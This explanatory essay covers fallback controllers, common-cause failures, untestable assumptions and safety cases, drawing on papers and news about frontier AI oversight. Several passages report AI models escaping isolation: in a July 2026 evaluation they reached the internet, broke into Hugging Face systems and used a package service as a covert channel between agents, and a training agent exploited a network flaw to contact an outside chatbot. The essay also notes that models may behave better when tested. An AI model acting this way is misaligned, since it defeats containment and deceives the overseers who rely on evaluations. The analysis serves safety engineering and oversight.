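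The researchers arranged that for their aircraft test. They trained the position network on 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, then tested it in conditions that included rain and snow. They did 100 calibration runs, followed by 900 test runs.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Missed faults | Below the theoretical bound at every setting |
| False alarms with a total tolerance of 5% | Close to zero |
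| Aircraft leaving the runway with a total tolerance of 10% | None |
| Stopped aircraft that would otherwise have left the runway | More than 80% |

This is good evidence that a small number of runs can calibrate an alarm for known conditions. The test does not measure how quickly protection declines in new conditions, because the calibration and test runs came from the same distribution.

The theorem also doesn't limit false alarms, since an alarm that stops every aircraft at once would satisfy it. The method produces such an alarm when it has too few recorded faults, and a total tolerance of 5 per cent requires at least 20.

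### Fallbacks with more choice

The 2023 method needs someone to define the recovery set in advance, which is difficult in a city. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) uses AI models to find safe places for a drone while conditions are still normal. A vision-language model looks for places such as empty flat roofs, and a language model lists possible dangers, such as being near a person or a heat source. A query can take several seconds, so the drone stores the answers. After an alarm, a fast planner looks for a path to one of the stored places that avoids the dangers.

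To recognise a danger, the robot compares a description of its surroundings with the list. It can treat a ladder as harmless but a person on a ladder as a hazard, even if no one has shown it an accident. The method was tested on data from a walking robot in a room under construction. With the best of three models for comparing texts, it recognised 82 per cent of the unsafe descriptions and 98 per cent of the safe ones. With the other two models, it recognised only 51 and 59 per cent of the unsafe descriptions.

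This fallback can handle more situations than the one from 2023, but it assumes more. The earlier fallback could brake the aircraft to a stop without its camera, whereas the new one needs working depth sensors and object detectors during the emergency. It also assumes a working alarm.

*CoCoNav* (2026), a method for robots that move through crowds, goes through a library of fallback plans if it can't certify the normal one. It also records the steps at which it can't certify any plan, so an operator can see when the robot is moving without a guarantee.

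### Weaker assumptions can fail too

Sinha and colleagues assume that the fallback's measurements are always correct and that disturbances stay within a known range. These assumptions are weaker than assuming that a neural network is reliable in the rain, but they can still be false.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a backup that corrects the controller's information about the car's surroundings instead of replacing the controller. The backup uses earlier data to infer which true situations could have produced each output of the perception network, and its safety theorem assumes that the actual situation is among them. In 54 simulated driving scenarios, the car was always safe with perfect perception but was safe in only 9 with the network alone. The correction made the car safe in 33 of the other 45. In the remaining 12, the actual situation was sometimes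 not among those the backup had inferred, which violated the theorem's assumption.

A fallback may also take over correctly and still be unable to keep the system safe. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) tests a safety filter for controllers that maintain a car's distance from the one in front. In one analysis, the fallback took over in 1.36 per cent of the steps, but only 149 of 180 runs were safe. According to the paper, the emergency fallback can leave the safety condition unmet.

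### Failures with a common cause

Suppose the main controller fails on one trip in 1,000, and the fallback fails one in 1,000 times it has to take over. If the failures are independent, both fail on one trip in a million. But if one in 20 of the main controller's failures comes from a power cut that also disables the fallback, both fail on about one trip in 20,000. Making the fallback's software more reliable would hardly change this figure.

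Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*. Power is only one such cause. If both controllers use the same clock and it runs slow, both will treat old readings as recent. If both use the same camera, dirt on the lens misleads both. Weather can connect parts that share no equipment. The rain that blinds the taxiing aircraft's camera also makes the runway slippery, so when the fallback takes over, it has to brake on a worse surface. A designer has to include the wet runway in the fallback plan's bounds, or the aircraft may slide off the runway.

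*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 163 works, raises the same concern about learned world models. If a safety filter uses the planner's corrupted camera images, map or internal state, it can repeat the planner's mistake. The review recommends that developers report which sensors a backup depends on, how long it may take to respond, how much control it has over the system, and in which states it can stop safely. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and similar systems, recommends testing safeguards together as well as individually, because a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can defeat several of them at once.

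Installing two copies of the same controller protects against a broken chip but not against a design fault, since both copies contain the fault. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours backups that use different algorithms or kinds of sensors.

*Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues for independent guards in more detail. A self-driving car uses machine learning to build a model of the road and the objects on it. A conventional program can act as a guard by checking whether each planned action is safe according to this model, and engineers can verify that program thoroughly. But if the model omits a pedestrian, the program will approve driving into them. The guard therefore needs either an assured model or a separate model of its own.

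Automatic emergency braking comes close to this. It can use a simple sensor, such as radar, and a few equations for the car's motion. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can give strong assurance for such a system within a very narrow operational design domain, such as frontal collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. The braking system does nothing about other hazards, and it may brake when the car was already planning to steer around the obstacle.

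One proposal is to add a third system between the main controller and the emergency brake. Suppose the main controller classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. Without the third system, the emergency brake would stop the car abruptly at the last moment. The third system, which uses a different learned model, detects a possibly dangerous obstruction earlier and makes the car change lanes. Nobody can fully verify this system, but it only has to reduce how often the car needs the emergency brake.

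This argument is weakest in its claim that the systems are "different". Bloomfield and Rushby accept that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but say it is hard to show how much the diversity helps in a particular case. Two learned models with different designs can still both miss a white lorry against a bright sky. The case for independence is stronger for a separate radar with its own power supply than for a second neural network, because engineers can inspect the wiring and list what the two systems share.

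### When a system can't simply stop

A warehouse vehicle is usually safe once it stands still, but an aircraft in flight has no such state. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, a runtime assurance system called Auto GCAS took over, levelled the wings and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

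Here the unverified main controller was a person, and the fallback was an active manoeuvre, which needs working control surfaces, correct information about the ground and enough height. If any of these is missing, switching off the automatic system doesn't help either.

An electricity grid, one of the first applications ARIA considered, has a similar problem. Supply has to match demand at every moment, and for a hospital, a blackout is the harm the controller should prevent. A fallback for an AI system that balances the grid would have to keep balancing it, perhaps with simpler rules and larger reserves. It would still need network measurements, and power stations that respond to its commands. Operators may also have to disconnect some customers to keep power on for the rest, so someone must decide in advance which harm the fallback may cause.

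Some software may have no safe controller to switch to. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI agents that work on engineering designs over a long period. Stopping an agent halfway through a change prevents further changes, but it can leave an updated drawing with a supporting simulation that still uses the old version.

Even after a successful stop, the system has to decide what to do next. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot carrying a mug when its path becomes unsafe. It could put the mug down if a suitable surface is within reach. Before continuing, it has to check that the area is clear, the mug is stable and the task still makes sense. Sinha and colleagues' method has no such check, so the aircraft can't return to normal operation by itself after an alarm.

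### Fifty needless stops

If the false-alarm probability is 5 per cent per run, 1,000 runs without a violation lead to up to about 50 needless stops on average. For a warehouse robot, this may mean a few minutes of lost work. On a road, hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, so the fallback adds its own risk.

Suppose one needless stop in 100 leads to a collision. Fifty needless stops per 1,000 runs then cause 0.5 collisions on average. If an assumption fails in two of those runs, and one of the failures would have ended in a crash, a perfect fallback prevents one collision, for a net reduction of 0.5. At a false-alarm probability of 10 per cent, needless stops cause about as many collisions as the fallback prevents.

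A robot can keep its collision rate low by stopping so often that it isn't useful. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) therefore asks developers to publish the collision rate together with how often the fallback takes over. Wang and colleagues also ask for task success and recovery success.

One way to reduce needless stops is to respond only to errors that would lead to a failure. A position error that is harmless for a stationary robot may crash a fast drone. Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, calculated the positions from which a taxiing aircraft would eventually leave the runway, and trained an alarm on the camera images from those positions. It identified failures better than alarms based on the size of the network's error or its uncertainty. However, it depends on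 a simulator that reproduces both the images and the aircraft's motion. If the simulator is inaccurate, a large perception error is still a sign of trouble, but the prediction that it will do no harm may be wrong.

### Where the chain of backups ends

A designer can add a fallback for the fallback, but the chain has to end. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* describes four stages, which the robot tries in order when it finds no permitted action: braking to a stop, reversing to an earlier position, searching for a new plan and asking a person to take over. The paper treats the stop as always available because designers verify the braking manoeuvre offline for every state in the operating envelope. On a floor outside that envelope, braking may fail, and the person asked to take over may have too little time or, like the instructor in the other F-16, may know what is wrong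 but be unable to do anything about it.

Other fallback chains end with an action that has less assurance than the ones before it. The driving system in *AutoAgent0* (2026) brakes if it can't find an acceptable recovery path, but the braking doesn't have to pass the test that the paths do. The malware detector in *Verifying Graceful Degradation in a Distributed Malware-Detection System with SPIN* (2026) queries a main server first, then an older one, and finally runs a reduced scan itself. This scan always returns a result, but may classify a malicious file as clean.

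Both designs are reasonable, since a car with no approved path still has to do something. But "the system always has a response" is a weaker claim than "the system is always safe", and a safety case has to state which one the last stage supports.

The chain of fallbacks has to end with a system that needs no backup and whose assumptions people can support with measurements and maintenance. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that the last barrier, such as force limits, hardware interlocks and fail-safe brakes, should work independently of a robot's general-purpose reasoning. A typical fail-safe brake uses a spring to press the pads against the wheel and electric power to hold them off. If the power fails, the brake closes without a sensor, a clock or a program. It still relies on the spring, the pads and the floor's grip. A technician can test the spring and pads every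 month, but the floor's grip may change within hours.

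## Assumptions that sensors cannot check

Several of the assumptions that matter most for advanced AI have no test comparable to checking the spring of a fail-safe brake or measuring a floor's grip by braking a vehicle on it. When one of these assumptions fails, the sensors either show nothing unusual or register the failure only after the harm has begun.

Suppose an AI system balances an electricity grid by deciding which power stations run, when large batteries charge and what customers pay each half-hour. A verifier has proved, relative to a model of the grid, that the system keeps the risk of a blackout below an agreed limit. Sensors report the voltage and load of every line, so monitors can check a great deal, but the proof also relies on assumptions they can't check, or can't check in time.

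### Effects and harms that nobody listed

The proof assumes that the model includes every effect that matters. Perhaps frequent switching slowly weakens the insulation in one type of transformer. If the model has no variable for insulation, the voltages will match its predictions until the transformers start to fail.

Around 1930, refrigerator manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons as coolants because these gases hardly burn and aren't very poisonous. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which no sensor in a kitchen could have detected. They found this by asking where the gases end up after they leave the refrigerator, not by responding to an alarm.

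Wang and colleagues point out that some learned models are designed to predict only what a system needs for its task. Such a model may not distinguish between two situations that lead to the same reward, even if one of them is dangerous.

The proof also assumes that the specification captures harm. If the grid's specification counts only blackouts that affect more than 10,000 homes, the AI system could meet it while repeatedly cutting off 9,000 homes in the same district. A monitor that checks the specification would report perfect compliance. Evidence of the harm has to come from elsewhere, such as complaints or hospital records.

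Real definitions have thresholds too. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI counts a risk as systemic if a model could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage in a single incident. This threshold helps to decide which risks need the most attention. But a monitor built on the definition would not flag a model that contributed to one death in each of 60 incidents, because no single incident would meet the threshold.

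### Operators, storms and simulated days

Human operators may have to approve the grid system's plans, and the proof may assume that they reject any plan that looks wrong. If the system produces 10,000 good plans in a row, both careful operators and operators who have stopped reading will approve them all, so the two can't be told apart until a bad plan arrives. The company could test operators by planting bad plans, much as airports test baggage screeners by adding fake images of weapons to X-rays of bags.

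Assumptions are harder to check in systems that talk to the public. A chatbot receives only what the user types, so if the user acts on its advice a week later, the chatbot gets no data about what happened.

Other assumptions concern rare events. Suppose the proof assumes that a storm cuts three major lines at the same time once every 10,000 years on average, but the true average is once every 1,000 years. There is a 98 per cent chance of seeing no such storm in 20 years of operation, so not seeing one is almost no evidence for the assumption. It would take about 3,000 years to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one, and the first one would cause the blackout.

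Near misses can provide evidence sooner. If the company assumes that storms cut two lines once every 100 years, but they do so once every 10, it can expect two such storms in 20 years. Under its assumption, the chance of two or more in that time would be below 2 per cent. But to draw conclusions about storms that cut three lines from storms that cut two, the company has to assume something about how the two kinds of storm are related.

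The last assumption is that the system will behave in use as it does in tests. If it completes 3,000 simulated days without a blackout, and real days are like the simulated ones, the company can be 95 per cent confident that the daily risk is below 0.1 per cent. That still allows a blackout about every three years. If one real day in 100 is of a kind the simulator never produces, the tests provide no information about such days, and a monitor can't compare the tests with reality until one occurs. Some AI models can also tell tests from real use, and may behave better in tests.

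### How planning finds a model's mistakes

A model can be accurate on average and badly wrong about the one plan that a planner picks. Suppose the grid's model predicts how much spare capacity each plan leaves for the evening. The true capacities have a standard deviation of 100 MW across plans, and the predictions contain random errors with the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed and independent, then when a prediction is above the mean, on average half of the excess is real and half is error. The table shows what happens when the planner chooses the plan with the highest prediction.

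| Plans compared | Predicted lead over the average plan | Real lead | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 10 | 218 MW | 109 MW | 109 MW |
| 1,000 | 458 MW | 229 MW | 229 MW |
| 1,000,000 | 688 MW | 344 MW | 344 MW |

Searching more plans finds better ones, but the model's overestimate grows as fast as the real improvement. A reserve of 200 MW would cover the error for about 98 per cent of plans picked at random, but for the plan the model rates best out of 1,000, the average error is more than 200 MW. An engineer who checked the model on random plans would find nothing wrong, and a monitor would detect the shortfall only in the evening, when customers need the power.

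Real model errors are often systematic, which makes the problem worse. If the model omits the heat limit of one power line, every plan that overloads the line looks better than it is, and a good planner will find those plans quickly. Similarly, Delgrange's warehouse robot preferred a shortcut because its model contained no forklifts there.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber measured the effect in *World Models* (2018). They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs, then trained a player entirely inside the imitation, scoring it by the number of time steps it survived. In early experiments, the player learned to move in ways that stopped the imitation's monsters from shooting. Making the imitation more random made its mistakes harder to exploit.

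| Randomness of the imitation | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 2,086 | 193 |
| Best setting | 918 | 1,092 |
| Higher still | 732 | 753 |

The player with the best score in the imitation did no better in the real game than a player that moved at random, which scored 210.

Optimisation can favour actions whose results a learned world model predicts too optimistically, and Wang and colleagues still count this among the basic difficulties of such models in their 2026 survey. They distinguish systems that consult a model before each action from systems that, like the game player, learn from imagined experience and may never consult the model again. The second kind is harder to monitor because it can keep behaviour learned from the model's errors but makes no predictions during operation that a monitor could compare with observations.

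One defence in the survey, a 2020 method called MOPO, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. The planner then favours unfamiliar states only when their predicted reward is high enough to outweigh the penalty. This helps as long as the model's uncertainty tracks its errors, but a planner that searches hard enough may find states where the estimated uncertainty is low and the predictions are wrong.

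Capable AI models have also found gaps in the barriers around them. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models got round the controls that separated them from the internet. They reached the internet through an internal service for software packages and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also wrote files to the service, using it as a message board between agents that should have been isolated from each other. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and the security response began the next day. A world model that described the service only as a way to deliver software would have left out the route the models took.

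### Premises that fail because the system uses them

In past records, demand for electricity is low at one in the morning, so the grid system lowers the price at that hour. Owners of electric cars set their chargers to wait for the low price. If 100,000 chargers of 7 kW start together, demand jumps by 700 MW when the model predicts low demand. The assumption that demand is low at that hour was true every night until the system lowered the price, so no monitor could have found it false beforehand.

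Zou refers to a distinction from research on causality between predicting what is likely to happen and working out what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. Records from before deployment can support the first, but a proof about the deployed system needs the second.

Retraining the model on newer data may not solve the problem. The new model will predict a peak at one and a quiet period at three, so the system will move the discount to three, and the chargers will follow. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies such loops and proves, under fairly strict mathematical conditions, that repeated retraining settles down if people react weakly enough to changes in the model, but programmable chargers react strongly.

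People can also adapt slowly. Warehouse workers who have learned that the braking vehicle always stops may step in front of it more often. If this makes emergencies five times as frequent, the vehicle that tests its brakes every six minutes has a crash every 4,000 hours instead of every 20,000, even though its brakes, its monitor and the floor have not changed. Somebody could find the trend in a log of emergency stops, but only by comparing the figures over months.

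### Closed domains and open ones

Critics of guaranteed safe AI think useful proofs about open-ended settings are infeasible. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs about AI in the physical world can at best cover rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods.

Other critics object that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains to show that proofs are feasible, but cite AI systems that might manipulate people in conversation to show that proofs are needed. These critics ask what a sound abstraction of human psychology would look like, and say they would rather see a demonstration than another paper.

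Dickson's point is less damaging than it sounds, because a guarantee that covers only an approximation can still be useful. The braking vehicle's guarantee covers only a range of braking rates, and its makers can limit it to the next six minutes, but it is useful because the range is narrow. The critics are right about persuasive chatbots, because nobody has a comparable range for what a reader might do.

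Supporters reply that narrower guarantees are still worth having. In the plan by Tegmark and Omohundro, a DNA synthesis machine would not operate without a proof of safety. Proving that a sequence is harmless would require a model of human biology. But a safety board could approve a list of sequences, and the proof would then only have to show that the machine makes only the sequences on that list.

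This guarantee has gaps, because a customer might order approved fragments and join them afterwards, and somebody else may own a machine without the check. Researchers would also have to wait for the board whenever they needed a new sequence. Even so, the list replaces a question that no program can answer with one that a short program can. Even a persuasive AI system would have to defeat the hardware or get the list changed before the machine would make an unlisted sequence.

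Supporters also argue that verifying the parts of a system leaves errors only where the model differs from the world or the specification differs from what people want. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified servers suggests that this is a real gain. But monitors are worst at finding these remaining errors. The weakened transformers are an example of the first kind, and the district without power is an example of the second.

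The complaint about switching between closed and open domains seems largely fair. Success with operating-system kernels and cryptographic libraries is not evidence that anyone can verify a system that talks to the public, and ARIA's turn to cybersecurity is a move towards closed domains. Guarantees in closed domains may still be useful, but how much they reduce overall risk depends on how much of the work people give to verified systems, because a company can always use an unverified one for the rest.

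### Safety cases and reasons for doubt

If no sensor can check an assumption, people can at least record it in a safety case, along with the reasons for doubting it. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the foundations of these cases need rethinking for frontier AI (the most capable models).

Engineers call a specific reason for doubt a *defeater*. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lists defeaters for a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025. Two reviewers examined separate branches of the argument and then criticised each other's work. DeepMind had already identified some of the problems.

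One defeater concerned the main claim, that the "AI model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The supporting argument covered only severe harm through scheming, in one kind of internal use. The claim could be false even if every step of the argument was correct, for instance if the model caused harm in some other way. The reviewers recommended narrowing the claim or adding arguments for the other routes to harm. They also recommended changing an argument that needs only one branch to hold into one that needs every branch to hold.

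A list of assumptions will include some that everybody knows are false. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* calls these *felicitous falsehoods*, a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. Its test is whether each is true enough for the decision at hand. One such assumption about the grid might be that the current has the same frequency everywhere. That is good enough for planning the next half-hour, but not for a fault that lasts a few milliseconds.

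The paper also warns that AI can now write coherent-looking documents that nobody understands. It proposes that the decision-maker state in writing what they understand, what they don't, and whether that gap matters. The paper describes tests of this understanding, but they have not yet been tried on anyone.

### Indicators, surprises and review dates

UL 4600, a standard for driverless cars and similar products that first appeared in 2020, connects the safety case to experience through *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt even if there hasn't been an accident. The data can come from a whole fleet, from staff reports or from new research, and may take months to collect. An indicator is therefore too slow to trigger a fallback, but it can reach assumptions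 that no single vehicle could check. The grid's safety case might contain these:

| Assumption | Known reason for doubt | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|
| The model includes every relevant effect | The AI system switches equipment more often than people did | Equipment failures per quarter that the model can't explain |
| The specification captures harm | It counts only large blackouts | Complaints and hospital reports from each district |
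| Operators reject bad plans | They have seen thousands of good ones | The share of planted bad plans they reject |
| Storms cut three lines every 10,000 years | Records are short, and the climate is changing | Storms per decade that cut two lines |
| Tests carry over to use | The simulator leaves out some kinds of day | The gap between simulated and measured reserves |

The company can gather evidence about the first assumption by counting how often something surprises it, even though nobody can measure an effect they haven't thought of. I. J. Good published a useful estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If the grid has had 200 incidents and 12 kinds have occurred only once, the chance is about 6 per cent. A company with this record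 shouldn't claim that its list of hazards is nearly complete. The estimate assumes that later incidents have the same causes as earlier ones, and it doesn't predict how bad the next surprise will be.

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying such indicators to AI models. Software would link each claim to its evidence, so that when the model, its use or an indicator changes, developers can see which claims they have to revise. The paper illustrates this with a safety case template for offensive cyber capabilities. The system would be only partly automatic, since people would still have to decide whether a claim holds given the new evidence.

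A fixed review date, like a permission that expires, doesn't depend on an alarm, so a review can catch failures that no indicator reveals. As with the vehicle's brake tests, a failure goes unnoticed for an average of half the interval between reviews, or six months if reviews are yearly. If each review catches only half of these failures, the average rises to 18 months.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a public document from May 2026, responds to Californian and EU rules. It promises updates as the company's processes and legal duties change. Blockport reports that OpenAI will assess the framework at least once a year and review its reports on the most capable models at least every six months. A model or its uses can change a great deal in six months, so such changes should also trigger reviews between the fixed dates.

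### What OpenAI reviews and what it publishes

In late 2026, AI developers are still working out what a safety case for a frontier model should contain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because the complexity that comes with new abilities makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

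According to 卜's Chinese summary, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the guidelines require a second member of the team to write a dissent report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. A six-month review lacks this kind of event trigger. The vetoes offer less protection than their number suggests if all the reviewers rely on the same document, and a dissenter from the same team may share the team's blind spots.

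OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by staff and public release. As 日本時事新聞 reports, a model has to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage, and the safeguards OpenAI relies on change from stage to stage. During research, these are mainly isolation and monitoring, because the company doesn't think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff use the model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code, so more depends on the model behaving as its developers intend.

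A monitor can test the assumption that no traffic leaves the training network. On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training used a flaw in the network's address system to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, a person began investigating three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the job 2.5 hours after that. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Output also stops if the control becomes unavailable. Neither the monitor nor the control can test the assumption that a model which behaved well in evaluations will also behave well for millions of users. OpenAI relies more on this assumption as access widens, and supports it with further evaluations, outside testers for its most capable models, and investigations after release.

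The public sees part of this evidence. OpenAI publishes system cards with the results of capability and safety tests, and its guidelines require it to disclose the findings of investigations into serious misalignment. The guidelines give internal oversight bodies access to the safety case, and auditors enough access to check it. Because the public isn't given the same access, outsiders may learn that an assumption was false before they learn that anyone had relied on it.

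*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* reports that frontier developers don't currently supply safety cases that a customer could build on. In its fictional example, a robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent starts from DeepMind's published safety case. The company has to withdraw the part of the argument that relies on assumptions about human oversight and develop its own. It can do so only because DeepMind published those assumptions.
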